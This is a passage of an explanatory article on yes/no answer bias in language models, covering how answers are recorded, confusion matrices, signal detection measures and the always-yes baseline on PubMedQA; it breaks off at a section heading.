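# Affirmative-answer bias in language models: yes/no questions and what confusion matrices reveal

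## Yes/no questions and how a model's answer is recorded

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. People can ask it questions in ordinary language, many of which call for a yes or a no. Affirmative-answer bias, or yes bias, is a model's tendency to answer "yes" more often than the correct answers and the model's knowledge warrant; a no bias is the opposite tendency. Researchers look for either bias with a confusion matrix, a table that counts, for each correct answer, how often the model gave each possible answer.

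Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024) tested seven models on 150 health questions in *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*. When asked "Can evening primrose oil help treat eczema?", OpenAI's GPT-4 replied that "some research suggests that it may help" with the symptoms. The correct answer is "no", because clinical evidence does not support the oil. Models also made the opposite mistake. When asked whether bleach can prevent COVID-19, models replied "no" and warned against drinking it, but the expected answer was "yes" because bleach disinfects surfaces.

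The claim under study is that models answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no" more often than chance and ignorance would produce. In *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025) asked a range of models 1,000 biomedical research questions and report that many of the models lean towards "yes" or "maybe".

Other researchers dispute the direction of the bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that five models leaned towards "no" on English legal texts. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, found a moderate lean towards "no" across all 12 of their models on questions about arithmetic, short stories and everyday knowledge. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might", and found strong leans in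 both directions, depending on the model. The kind of statement may also matter. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) confirms an affirmative lean on plain propositional logic but reports the reverse for claims about what must be the case.

None of these four tests used medical questions, so they do not refute the Swedish result, but they do suggest that a lean found in one setting may not hold in another. Mistakes on medical questions also vary. In an example from *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), the smaller OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini answered "no" when asked whether antiplatelet drugs lower mortality in people with intermittent claudication, which is leg pain caused by narrowed arteries. The reference answer was "yes".

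### The forms a question can take

The simplest format allows two answers, "yes" and "no". It suits testing because a computer can mark the replies and because it resembles what people type. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues note that users often search for advice in the form "Can X cure Y?" However, a model without the relevant knowledge must still choose one of the two answers, and its choice doesn't show that the knowledge was missing.

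Some tests therefore add "maybe" as a third answer. The best-known biomedical example is PubMedQA, which Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built from the abstracts of medical papers. One of its automatically generated items asks whether liver grafts from selected older donors suffer significantly more ischaemia-reperfusion injury, the damage that occurs when blood returns to tissue deprived of it. The source paper reported that they do not, so the correct answer is "no". The third option lets a model express uncertainty, but it also complicates testing for bias, since a model can favour "maybe" too.

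A tester can also pose the same choice without the words "yes" and "no". Braun showed models a contract clause and asked either "Is this clause valid?" or what kind of clause it was, with the options "Valid" and "Void". The clause was the same in both versions, so any systematic difference between the two sets of replies comes from the phrasing. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, also labelled the options A and B, and swapped the labels between trials because a model may favour A. For the primrose question, A might stand for "the oil helps" in half the trials and for "the oil does not help" in the rest.

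Tests also differ in whether the question comes with a text to answer from. In PubMedQA, the model reads a paper's abstract with the conclusion removed. *From Voting to Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes how BioASQ, a long-running competition in biomedical question answering, supplies evidence snippets from the literature. Without a text, the model must rely on what it retained from training. Bhatt and Ivanova used both kinds of question in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*. One set has standalone questions, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" The other provides context, such as telling the model that Chao is making Yan's job easier before asking whether Chao is helping Yan. Three of the four model families they tested leaned towards "yes" on the standalone questions and towards "no" on those with context, at least when the prompt contained no worked examples.

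A test's name does not always show whether models must read a passage or answer from memory. The Swedish version of PubMedQA keeps the original questions, but its items average only about 82 characters, roughly the length of a question alone. The models in that study were probably answering from memory, although Jin and colleagues designed the original task to test reading.

### From a model's output to a recorded answer

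A model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it picks one. A tester can check whether the model answered "yes" using either the finished text or the token probabilities.

Reading the text means searching the model's written reply, which is what a user would see, for "yes" or "no". This works well when the model keeps to the requested format. Of the 152,788 yes/no replies that Braun processed, 99.4% contained only the one-word answer, sometimes with a full stop. It works less well on looser replies. In tests by Fernández-Pichel and colleagues, one model answered a question about ankle braces and fractures with "No" and then wrote that braces do provide support and stability during healing. A program that checks only the first word would record this reply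 as "no", but the researchers classed such replies as ambiguous.

Alternatively, the tester can record an answer without having the model write one. At the point where the answer should begin, the tester compares the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No", meaning the logarithm of the probability the model gives each word as its next output. The word with the higher value counts as the answer. This gives a result for every question and, unlike a single written word, shows how close the decision was.

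Spelling complicates the comparison because "Yes" with a space in front, "Yes" without one, and lower-case "yes" are different tokens. In both of their studies, Bhatt and Ivanova add up the probabilities of the spaced and unspaced forms before comparing. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, instead take the most probable form on each side, because a program that always picks the most probable token would write that form. The two rules can disagree. Suppose the spaced "Yes" has a probability of 0.30, the unspaced "Yes" 0.05, and a single form of "No" 0.33. Adding gives "yes", 0.35 against 0.33, but a program that always picks the most probable token would write "No".

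A worse problem arises when the model is about to write neither word. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed a model an exam question and asked it to forecast how many readers would answer correctly, choosing from five permitted numbers. In 118 of 120 trials with one small model, the most probable next token was a letter from A to D, which meant the model was about to answer the exam question instead of making a forecast. The five numbers typically had a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, but the scoring method still returned a forecast because it only compared them with one another. Comparing "Yes" with "No" has the same weakness, since one probability is larger even when both are negligible. The paper recommends checking the total probability of the permitted answers before trusting the comparison.

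How often the two readings differ depends on the model. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared them on multiple-choice questions. For the smallest chat model in Meta's Llama 2 series, the option with the highest first-token probability differed from the option in the written reply on 66% of opinion questions and 51% of exam questions. Its exam accuracy was 41.0% when scored by the written reply and 34.9% when scored by the probabilities. For the largest model in the series, the two readings differed on only 13% of exam questions. Newer models follow formats better, but many published results on bias toward yes or no come from models about as old as these and use only one reading.

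### Base models, instruction tuning and reasoning

The kind of model limits how its answer can be recorded. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. For this reason, researchers often compare log-probabilities when they study base models. Instruction-tuned models, such as public chatbots, are trained further on examples of following instructions, and they usually answer. However, they may begin with a word such as "Sure", which makes the first token an unreliable record of the answer.

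Many recent models can also write out intermediate steps before answering, which developers call reasoning or thinking. The first token after the question is then part of the reasoning, so a tester has to wait for the final answer or switch reasoning off. Hasan and colleagues switched it off wherever a model allowed this, so their findings describe immediate answers. Huang tested ten models under 23 settings, some with reasoning on and others with it off.

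### Replies that are neither yes nor no

A model may refuse to answer, ask a question back, or produce something a program cannot interpret. In the Swedish benchmark, one small Llama 3.1 model told the user to see a medical professional on 74% of questions. Hasan and colleagues could find neither a "yes" nor a "no" in 61.5% of the replies from the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model they tested. A small Qwen model failed to follow the format up to 96% of the time, so they forced it to choose between "yes" and "no".

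How a tester scores such replies can greatly change the result. Hasan and colleagues counted them as wrong, which gave the DeepSeek model an accuracy of 20%. On the questions it did answer, its accuracy was about 52%, little better than chance. Neither figure shows the most important result, that the model correctly answered almost none of the questions whose answer was "no". Counting refusals as "no" would be even worse, because it would make the model appear biased toward "no" when it had not answered.

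Researchers should count invalid outputs separately and report that count beside the score. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that 98.49% of outputs were valid on a task with four answer labels, and it leaves the rest out of its scores. So few are missing that the omission can hardly matter. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), the weakest models produced so many invalid outputs that the average confusion matrix was distorted, and the pattern of real mistakes emerged only after the researchers excluded those models.

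### The four cells

Once every reply has a label, a tester can fill in the matrix. The counts below come from Jayakumar and Thilak, who asked LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes images as well as text, whether a given object was in a picture. The object was present in 1,500 cases and absent in 1,500.

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer "yes"** | 1,174 true positives | 326 false negatives |
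| **Correct answer "no"** | 182 false positives | 1,318 true negatives |

"Positive" here means the answer "yes", so a correct "yes" to the question of whether a drug causes bleeding is a true positive, even though the news is bad. GPT-4's reply about primrose oil is a false positive, and GPT-4o-mini's reply about antiplatelet drugs is a false negative. If a test allows "maybe", its confusion matrix needs a third row and a third column, and refusals need another column.

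The left-hand column adds up to 1,356, so the model answered "yes" to 45% of all questions (the yes share). Jayakumar and Thilak then reread the same run by comparing the log-probabilities of lower-case "yes" and "no" without a leading space, two forms the model never wrote in 9,000 replies. Under this rule, 264 false negatives became true positives, 660 true negatives became false positives, and the yes share rose to 76%. A researcher with only the second reading would have reported a strong yes bias in a model that wrote "yes" slightly less than half the time. Jayakumar and Thilak could not tell whether any published result depends on this rule, because none of the six papers they surveyed states how it read the answers. Their questions were about pictures, but the problem comes from how tokens are spelled, so it can also affect text-only tests that read log-probabilities.

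### One answer and no matrix

People who use a model never see such a table. Someone who asks whether a treatment works gets a single reply, in a form that invites trust. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* points out that a search engine returns documents for the user to interpret, while a language model returns a direct conversational answer. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues put the accuracy of models on yes/no health questions at about 80%. From that figure, a person asking about eczema can't know whether the errors are mostly useless remedies endorsed or useful ones dismissed. If a model answers "yes" almost regardless of the question, its "yes" is weak evidence that a treatment works, and the user can't discover this from one conversation.

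Software is more vulnerable than a person to a misleading yes or no, because a person may doubt the answer or ask again. Developers use models as safety gates that allow or block requests, and as judges that pass or fail other models' output. In these roles, Huang observes, the system treats the one-word verdict as the model's judgment.

*Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* tested six models on whether a patient's case met the conditions for payment, with a third answer for cases that the record could not settle. The models recognised only 45% to 70% of these unsettled cases. For the rest, they answered "eligible" or "ineligible" without support from the file. Because every output was well formed, a payment system could have processed these unsupported answers like any others.

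## How a confusion matrix separates leaning from knowing

Suppose a tester asks two models 200 yes/no questions. The correct answer is "yes" for 100 of them (the yes-items) and "no" for the other 100 (the no-items). Model A gets 90 yes-items and 30 no-items right. Model B gets 60 of each right. Both models are 60% accurate, but their confusion matrices are different.

| | A answers "yes" | A answers "no" | B answers "yes" | B answers "no" |
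|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100 yes-items** | 90 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| **100 no-items** | 70 | 30 | 40 | 60 |

Model A answers "yes" to 160 of 200 questions (80%), though the correct answer to half of them is "no". Of its 80 mistakes, 70 are "yes" answers to questions where the correct answer is "no". Model B also makes 80 mistakes, but 40 are wrong "yes" answers and 40 are wrong "no" answers.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a pair, the open models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, which were tested on when to call an outside tool. Their accuracies, averaged over examples that needed the tool and examples that didn't, were 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

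### Scores built from the four cells

The recall of a class, here "yes" or "no", is the share of questions with that correct answer that the model gets right. A's recall of "yes" is 0.90 and its recall of "no" is 0.30. Medical papers call these two numbers sensitivity and specificity, but "sensitivity" has another meaning in signal detection theory, introduced below.

Precision instead measures how often a given answer from the model is correct. A answers "yes" to 160 questions and is right on 90 of them, so the precision of its "yes" is 0.56. It answers "no" to 40 and is right on 30, so the precision of its "no" is 0.75. A's "no" is therefore better evidence than its "yes", which raises the chance that the correct answer is "yes" only from 50% to 56%.

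Researchers often combine these numbers into a single score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the average of F1 over the classes. The Matthews correlation measures how closely the answers track the correct labels, from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (always right). With TP, TN, FP and FN for the true and false positives and negatives, its formula is:

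(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For A this is 2,000 / 8,000, and for B it is 2,000 / 10,000.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| F1 for "yes" | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| F1 for "no" | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Macro F1 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The two models have equal accuracy, but B has the higher macro F1 and A has the higher Matthews correlation. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)*, recommend the Matthews correlation because it is high only when a model does well in all four cells. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, also prefer it to balanced accuracy. However, it detects a lean poorly. Its square is the product of two quantities,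 the sum of the recalls minus one and the sum of the precisions minus one. The first is 0.20 for both models, but the second is 0.31 for A and 0.20 for B, because A's few "no" answers are fairly reliable. A model with the opposite lean, 30 yes-items and 90 no-items right, would score 0.25, the same as A. A reader needs the two recalls separately to see a lean and its direction.

### How the base rate changes the score

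The base rate, written π, is the fraction of questions whose correct answer is "yes". A model gets its recall of "yes" on that fraction and its recall of "no" on the rest, so:

accuracy = π × (recall of "yes") + (1 − π) × (recall of "no")

A's accuracy is 0.30 + 0.60π, where the slope, 0.60, is the gap between its two recalls. B's two recalls are equal, so its accuracy does not depend on π. The following figures assume that each model's recalls stay the same when the mix of questions changes.

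| Share of yes-items | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A | 42% | 60% | 78% |
| Accuracy of B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Precision of A's "yes" | 24% | 56% | 84% |
| Macro F1 of A | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Macro F1 of B | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Matthews correlation of A | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Matthews correlation of B | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

A's accuracy varies by 36 points across the tests, although the model is the same. On the test with 80% yes-items, A looks far better than B, but a program that always answered "yes" would score 80%, which is higher than both.

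Macro F1 counts the classes equally, but it still depends on the base rate because precision does. It ranks B first on the balanced test and A first when 80% of the items are yes-items. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on measuring AI performance in medical imaging, warns that precision, accuracy and F1 all depend on the base rate. *Mind your prevalence!* shows that the Matthews correlation can be written in terms of the two recalls and the base rate, so it also varies with the test, though less in this example. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.60 throughout because it is the average of the two recalls, which do not change.

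### Sensitivity and criterion

The recalls show that A leans, but not how well it would do without its lean. To estimate that, researchers use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example from medicine. In 1949 Garland, president of the Radiological Society of North America, observed that radiologists sometimes disagreed about the same X-ray. They disagreed partly because some needed less evidence than others to report a problem. Radiologists then learned to read every image with a low threshold first and re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold.

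The theory treats each question as producing some amount of evidence for "yes". Yes-items produce more of it on average than no-items, but the two groups overlap. The responder answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. A language model's log-probability for "Yes" minus its log-probability for "No" can serve as this evidence.

Two numbers then describe the responder. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between them. Let H be the hit rate, which is the recall of "yes", and F the false-yes rate, which is one minus the recall of "no":

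d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. For A, H is 0.90 and F is 0.70, which gives d′ ≈ 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76 and c ≈ −0.90. For B, H is 0.60 and F is 0.40, which gives d′ ≈ 0.51 and c = 0. A negative criterion means a lean towards "yes". Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning.

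On these figures, A distinguishes yes-items from no-items better than B, although their accuracies are equal. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives a starker example from memory research. Two people taking a face recognition test both have a d′ of 2.0, but one correctly classifies 84% of the faces as old or new and the other only 74%. The person with the lower score recognises 98% of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old.

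The theory also puts a price on A's lean. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) writes the same model in the other direction, so that d′ and c predict the answers:

probability of "yes" on a yes-item = Φ(d′/2 − c)

probability of "yes" on a no-item = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ is the inverse of z and converts standard deviations back into a proportion. With A's d′ and a neutral criterion of zero, the first line gives Φ(0.38), so A would get about 65% of yes-items right and the same share of no-items. Its lean therefore lowers its accuracy on the balanced test by about five points. Most of A's mistakes would remain without the lean, because its knowledge is weak.

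With only 100 questions per class, chance can also affect the results. A's advantage in d′ is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.28, so the test does not establish that A has greater knowledge than B. The difference in c is 0.90, with a standard error of about 0.14, which is far too large to attribute to chance. A test can therefore be large enough to detect a strong lean but too small to rank two models by knowledge.

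d′ and c can also be used to see how a change in method affected the results. For Jayakumar and Thilak's LLaVA-1.5 run, the first reading gives d′ ≈ 1.95 and c ≈ +0.19, and the second, from lower-case tokens, gives d′ ≈ 1.58 and c ≈ −0.95. The second reading mainly moved the threshold, but it also made present and absent objects harder to tell apart.

### Assumptions behind the two numbers

These formulas assume that the evidence for each group follows a bell curve and that the two curves are equally wide, which statisticians call equal variance. Yes/no answers alone are not enough to test these assumptions. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal-variance assumption more doubtful than the bell-curve one.

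In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found that the two curves had unequal widths in three small language models. The narrower curve was an estimated 0.52 to 0.84 times as wide as the other. However, Cacioli compared the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to trivia questions, which is a different task from answering "yes" or "no".

If such a difference held for A, the accuracy lost to its lean would change. Suppose the curve for no-items is 0.6 times as wide as the curve for yes-items. A's two recalls would then imply an accuracy of about 74% at the best threshold on the balanced test. If the curve for yes-items were narrower by the same ratio, the best threshold would reach only about 60%, and A would have lost almost no accuracy by leaning. The estimate of 65% is therefore rough, whereas the recalls and the yes share don't depend on any assumption about the curves.

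Log-probabilities avoid this problem because they give a graded measure of evidence for every question. A tester can apply every possible threshold to them and plot the hit rate against the false-yes rate at each one. The area under the resulting ROC curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen yes-item has more evidence for "yes" than a randomly chosen no-item. Wixted explains that this measure of sensitivity depends very little on the shape of the two distributions.

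Graded evidence, such as log-probabilities, is most useful when a model hardly varies its answer. A model that says "yes" to everything has H = F = 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false "yes" answers, and 1 to the number of items in each class. With 100 items per class, the always-yes model then gets d′ = 0 and c ≈ −2.6. With 1,000 per class, c is about −3.3, so its exact value depends on the size of the test. A d′ of zero does not prove that the model can't tell the two classes apart, since its log-probabilities might still separate them.

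Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Laubrock therefore calculated d′ from the log-probabilities. In several cases it was clearly negative, meaning that human texts produced more evidence for "AI" than AI texts did. A lean toward one answer cannot explain a negative d′, because it shifts the evidence for every text equally and leaves their order unchanged.

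The criterion's zero point also depends on the test. Dong and colleagues stress that a criterion calculated from yes/no labels varies with the mix of examples, so comparing it across benchmarks is unsafe. For example, Bhatt and Ivanova's no-items include "Does a trolley bask in the sun?", and they chose such random pairings because models reject them most easily. If they had asked about nocturnal animals instead of trolleys, a model with the same threshold would probably have answered "yes" to more of the no-items, and its criterion would have looked more affirmative.

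### When a lean is sensible

A responder who knows that most answers are "yes" should say "yes" when in doubt. How far it should lean follows from the odds. Before any evidence, the odds that the answer is "yes" are π/(1 − π). The evidence multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is for a yes-item than for a no-item. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the best policy is to say "yes" whenever the resulting odds exceed 1. That happens when:

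likelihood ratio > (1 − π)/π

On a balanced test, the best threshold is therefore 1. Under equal variance, A's actual threshold is e^(c × d′), or about 0.50, so A answers "yes" even when the evidence is nearly twice as probable for a no-item as for a yes-item. Setting (1 − π)/π equal to that threshold gives π ≈ 0.66, which means A's lean would be optimal on a test with about 66% yes-items. A would score about 70% on that test, compared with 65% with a neutral criterion.

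At a base rate of 80%, the best threshold falls to 0.25, so A doesn't lean far enough toward "yes". This is why its score of 78% was worse than the 80% it would have got by answering "yes" every time. Even with the best threshold, A would score only slightly above 80%.

The right amount of lean also depends on how much the model knows. The optimal criterion is ln[(1 − π)/π] / d′, so a model with a smaller d′ should lean further. At a base rate of 66%, the best criterion is −0.90 for A and −1.35 for B. B has no lean, and adopting one could raise its accuracy at that base rate from 60% to about 67%.

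In *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024) note that the best criterion depends on the rewards for each answer as well as on the base rate. If endorsing a useless remedy does twice the harm of dismissing a useful one, the threshold doubles to 2(1 − π)/π. A's lean would then be optimal only if about 80% of the items were yes-items. People do not reliably find the best criterion either. In the experiments that Koß and colleagues review, they often moved their criterion too little when the base rate changed.

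On the balanced test, A has a yes bias because it says "yes" more often than the correct answers and its knowledge justify. If 66% of the correct answers were "yes", the same recall on yes-items and no-items would be sensible. But a model can only guess the base rate unless the prompt gives it, so A may be following a rule that worked well on other questions.

A tester can examine this by stating the base rate and checking whether the answers shift by the right amount. Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" for every text by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16, or about 2.77. The stated figure did affect the answers, but the log-odds rose by less than this in base models and by more in most models with further training.

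### Reconciling the measures in published studies

Researchers report leans in several ways. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova subtract the number of "no" answers from the number of "yes" answers and divide by the number of questions. In *RBCorr*, they use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each label's share of the correct answers and its share of the model's answers. Other researchers subtract one recall from the other. Hasan and colleagues reported the lower of the two recalls for each of their 29 models.

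| Measure on the balanced test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ("yes" answers − "no" answers) / questions | +0.60 | 0 |
| Recall of "yes" − recall of "no" | +0.60 | 0 |
| Total variation distance | 0.30 | 0 |
| Lower recall | 0.30 | 0.60 |

On balanced data, the first two measures are always equal. The yes share is (H + F)/2, so "yes" answers minus "no" answers, as a fraction of all questions, is H + F − 1, which is also H minus the recall of "no". Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, instead subtract H from the recall of "no", so they would record A's gap as −0.60.

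The two values of 0.30 for A match only by coincidence. With two balanced classes, the total variation distance is half the absolute recall gap. The lower of the two recalls is the accuracy minus that same half, so it falls when a model is less accurate as well as when it leans more. For example, a model that guesses at random with equal odds has a lower recall of 0.50 but no lean.

The measures can conflict when the data are unbalanced. With 80% yes-items, A answers "yes" 86% of the time and B 56% of the time. The difference between the counts becomes +0.72 for A and +0.12 for B, although B is equally accurate on both classes. The total variation distance becomes 0.06 for A and 0.24 for B, which makes B look like the more biased model. Bhatt and Ivanova avoid this problem by using balanced data. The recall gap stays at +0.60 for A and 0 for B whatever the share of yes-items, so it is the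 safest of these measures for comparing tests with different base rates.

Even the recall gap depends on knowledge as well as lean. If A kept its criterion c at −0.90 but its d′ rose from 0.76 to 3, the gap would shrink from 0.60 to about 0.27. A stronger model can therefore look less biased even if it is just as ready to say "yes". A study that compares models of different ability should report d′ and c alongside the gap.

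When a test is balanced, a reader can often rebuild the matrix from the published figures. In *RBCorr*, the smaller Llama 3.1 base model had an accuracy of 59.0% on questions about short stories and a total variation distance of 0.410. The two recalls must therefore add up to 1.18 and differ by 0.82, which makes them about 1.00 and 0.18. The distance doesn't show which recall is higher, but Bhatt and Ivanova report that the models leaned towards "no" on these tests, so this one must have got practically every no-item right and only about 18% of the yes-items. These recalls are evidence that the model wasn't mostly guessing, even though its accuracy was only 59%. A model guessing with the same lean would also have rejected most of the yes-items, but it would have answered "yes" to a fair number of the no-items. This model did so for almost none of them, and correcting its log-probabilities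 raised its accuracy to about 88%.

### Tests with a third answer

Suppose the tester adds 100 questions whose correct answer is "maybe" and lets A use all three answers:

| | A answers "yes" | A answers "no" | A answers "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 yes-items** | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| **100 no-items** | 53 | 19 | 28 |
| **100 maybe-items** | 68 | 10 | 22 |

Recall, precision and F1 are still calculated one class at a time. Recall is 0.80 for "yes", 0.19 for "no" and 0.22 for "maybe", accuracy is 40%, and macro F1 is 0.36. With three classes, there is no longer a single recall gap, so the off-diagonal cells are needed to see the direction of the mistakes. A answers "yes" to 53 no-items but "no" to only 5 yes-items. It answers "yes" to 68 maybe-items and "no" to 10. Of its 179 mistakes, 121 are "yes" answers.

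The total variation distance also works for three answers, and here it is 0.34, but it leaves out more detail when there are more labels. Bhatt and Ivanova asked models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On one dataset, the same small Llama model had a distance of 0.333. A model gets this distance if it never uses one of the labels, no matter which, and uses each of the others at least a third of the time. The answer counts show that this model never chose "contradiction".

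A third answer can also help check the equal-variance assumption. If "maybe" lies between "no" and "yes" on a single scale of evidence, the three answers work like a three-point rating. Counting only "yes" as affirmative gives H = 0.80 and F = 0.53 for A. Counting both "yes" and "maybe" gives H = 0.95 and F = 0.81. Both pairs yield d′ ≈ 0.77, as equal variance predicts. Clearly different values would have been evidence against the assumption.

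### Why a model leaned

A confusion matrix doesn't record why a model chose an answer. Model A's 70 false "yes" answers could come from a preference for the word "yes", from agreement with whatever the question suggests, or from false beliefs about those 70 topics, and all three would fill the same cell. To tell them apart, a tester has to change the question and compare several matrices.

Song and colleagues asked the same questions in yes/no form and as a choice between two written-out answers. They measure the preference for a word as half the change in the recall gap. If A's gap fell from +0.60 to +0.20 when it chose between written-out answers, two thirds of the gap would depend on the yes/no format, and the rest would need another explanation.

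Dong and colleagues instead reversed the wording, asking questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means that the model should act. A model that prefers the word "no" looks reluctant to act under the original wording and eager under the reversed one, while a truly reluctant model looks reluctant under both. Of the 16 models tested this way, four mainly preferred the word "no", and the other twelve remained reluctant to act after the researchers removed that preference from the estimate.

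## What answering "yes" to everything scores on biomedical tests

A program that answers "yes" to every question needs no medical knowledge. A model's accuracy is therefore evidence of knowledge only if it beats that program's score, the always-yes score. On PubMedQA and BioASQ, that score is nearly always above 50% and has reached 77%.

### Where PubMedQA's questions come from

Jin and colleagues built their test from papers in PubMed, a search engine for biomedical papers. About 760,000 of these papers have a question as their title, and about 120,000 of those have an abstract divided into parts such as "Methods" and "Results". In a test item made from such a paper, the title is the question, the abstract without its conclusion is the text to read, and the conclusion holds the answer. One question is whether taking statins before coronary bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular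 heartbeat, afterwards. According to the abstract, 16% of the patients who took statins had atrial fibrillation, compared with 33% of the others, so the label is "yes".

Two medical students labelled 1,000 of these items, but only one of them read the conclusions. When their labels differed, they discussed the item and dropped it if they still disagreed. They also set aside about half of the titles they looked at, because "yes", "no" or "maybe" would not have answered them.

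The students needed a rule for "maybe", since almost any medical claim holds for some patients and fails for others. They chose "yes" if the paper found a significant difference between the groups it compared, and "no" if it did not. They used "maybe" only when the answer depended on conditions, or when the question covered several things with different answers. A "no" in PubMedQA may therefore mean just that one study found no significant difference. A model that answers "yes" because larger studies found an effect would still get the item wrong.

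Of the 1,000 items, 55.2% have the label "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe".

Jin and colleagues also automatically generated 211,300 training items from papers whose titles are statements. They turned each title into a question and labelled it "yes" unless the title's main verb was negated. For example, "Spontaneous electrocardiogram alterations predict ventricular fibrillation in Brugada syndrome" became a question beginning with "Do" and was labelled "yes". In this set, 92.8% of the labels are "yes", 7.2% are "no" and none are "maybe".

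### The always-yes score on PubMedQA

On the expert-labelled items, an always-yes responder is right 55.2% of the time. Its recall is 1 for "yes" and 0 for the other two answers, so its balanced accuracy is 33.3%. The precision of its "yes" is 0.552, which gives:

F1 for "yes" = 2 × 0.552 × 1 / (0.552 + 1) ≈ 0.711

The other two F1 values are zero, and the three average about 0.24. On the automatically labelled items, the same responder would have an accuracy of 92.8% but a balanced accuracy of 50% and a macro F1 of 0.48.

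Jin and colleagues included the always-yes responder in their comparison, which used 500 of the expert-labelled items as a test set. The results below are from 2019, before today's large language models.

| Responder | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 55.2% | 0.24 |
| BiLSTM, trained on expert labels only | 55.2% | 0.24 |
| Word statistics, trained on expert labels only | 53.9% | 0.36 |
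| BioBERT, trained on expert labels only | 57.0% | 0.29 |
| BioBERT, best version | 68.1% | 0.53 |
| One person, without the conclusion | 78.0% | 0.72 |
| One person, with the conclusion | 90.4% | 0.84 |

The BiLSTM, an older type of neural network, was trained on only 450 labelled items at a time. Its two scores are so close to the always-yes scores that it must have learned little more than to say "yes". The system based on word statistics was less accurate than the BiLSTM, but its macro F1 was 50% higher because it got some of the items right whose answer wasn't "yes". BioBERT, a small model trained on biomedical papers, was barely better than always-yes until it was also trained on the larger training sets.

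Later systems overtook the single human reader on accuracy. The highest entry on PubMedQA's public leaderboard, from November 2023, is GPT-4 with a prompting method called Medprompt, at 82.0%. Only three of the 25 entries include a macro F1, and one of those is the human reader. The only large language model among the three, GPT-3.5 combined with a system called Z-Code++, had higher accuracy than the human reader (79.6% against 78.0%) but a lower macro F1 (0.56 against 0.72).

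That gap comes mostly from "maybe". A responder that got every yes-item and no-item right but never said "maybe" would have an accuracy of 89% and a macro F1 of at most 0.64. If the test set has the same mix of labels as the full 1,000, the GPT-3.5 system's two scores are possible only if it got almost none of the maybe-items right. PubMedBERT is at the bottom of the leaderboard at 55.8%, which is three more correct answers out of 500 than always answering "yes" would get. Without a macro F1, nobody can tell whether PubMedBERT said "yes" to nearly everything.

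If testers drop the maybe-items and ask for a plain yes or no, the share of yes-items rises to 62%, and so does the accuracy of always answering "yes". Model B from the previous section, which has no lean, would then score 60%, less than always answering "yes". Model A, which leans towards "yes", would score about 67%.

### Why question titles tend to have affirmative answers

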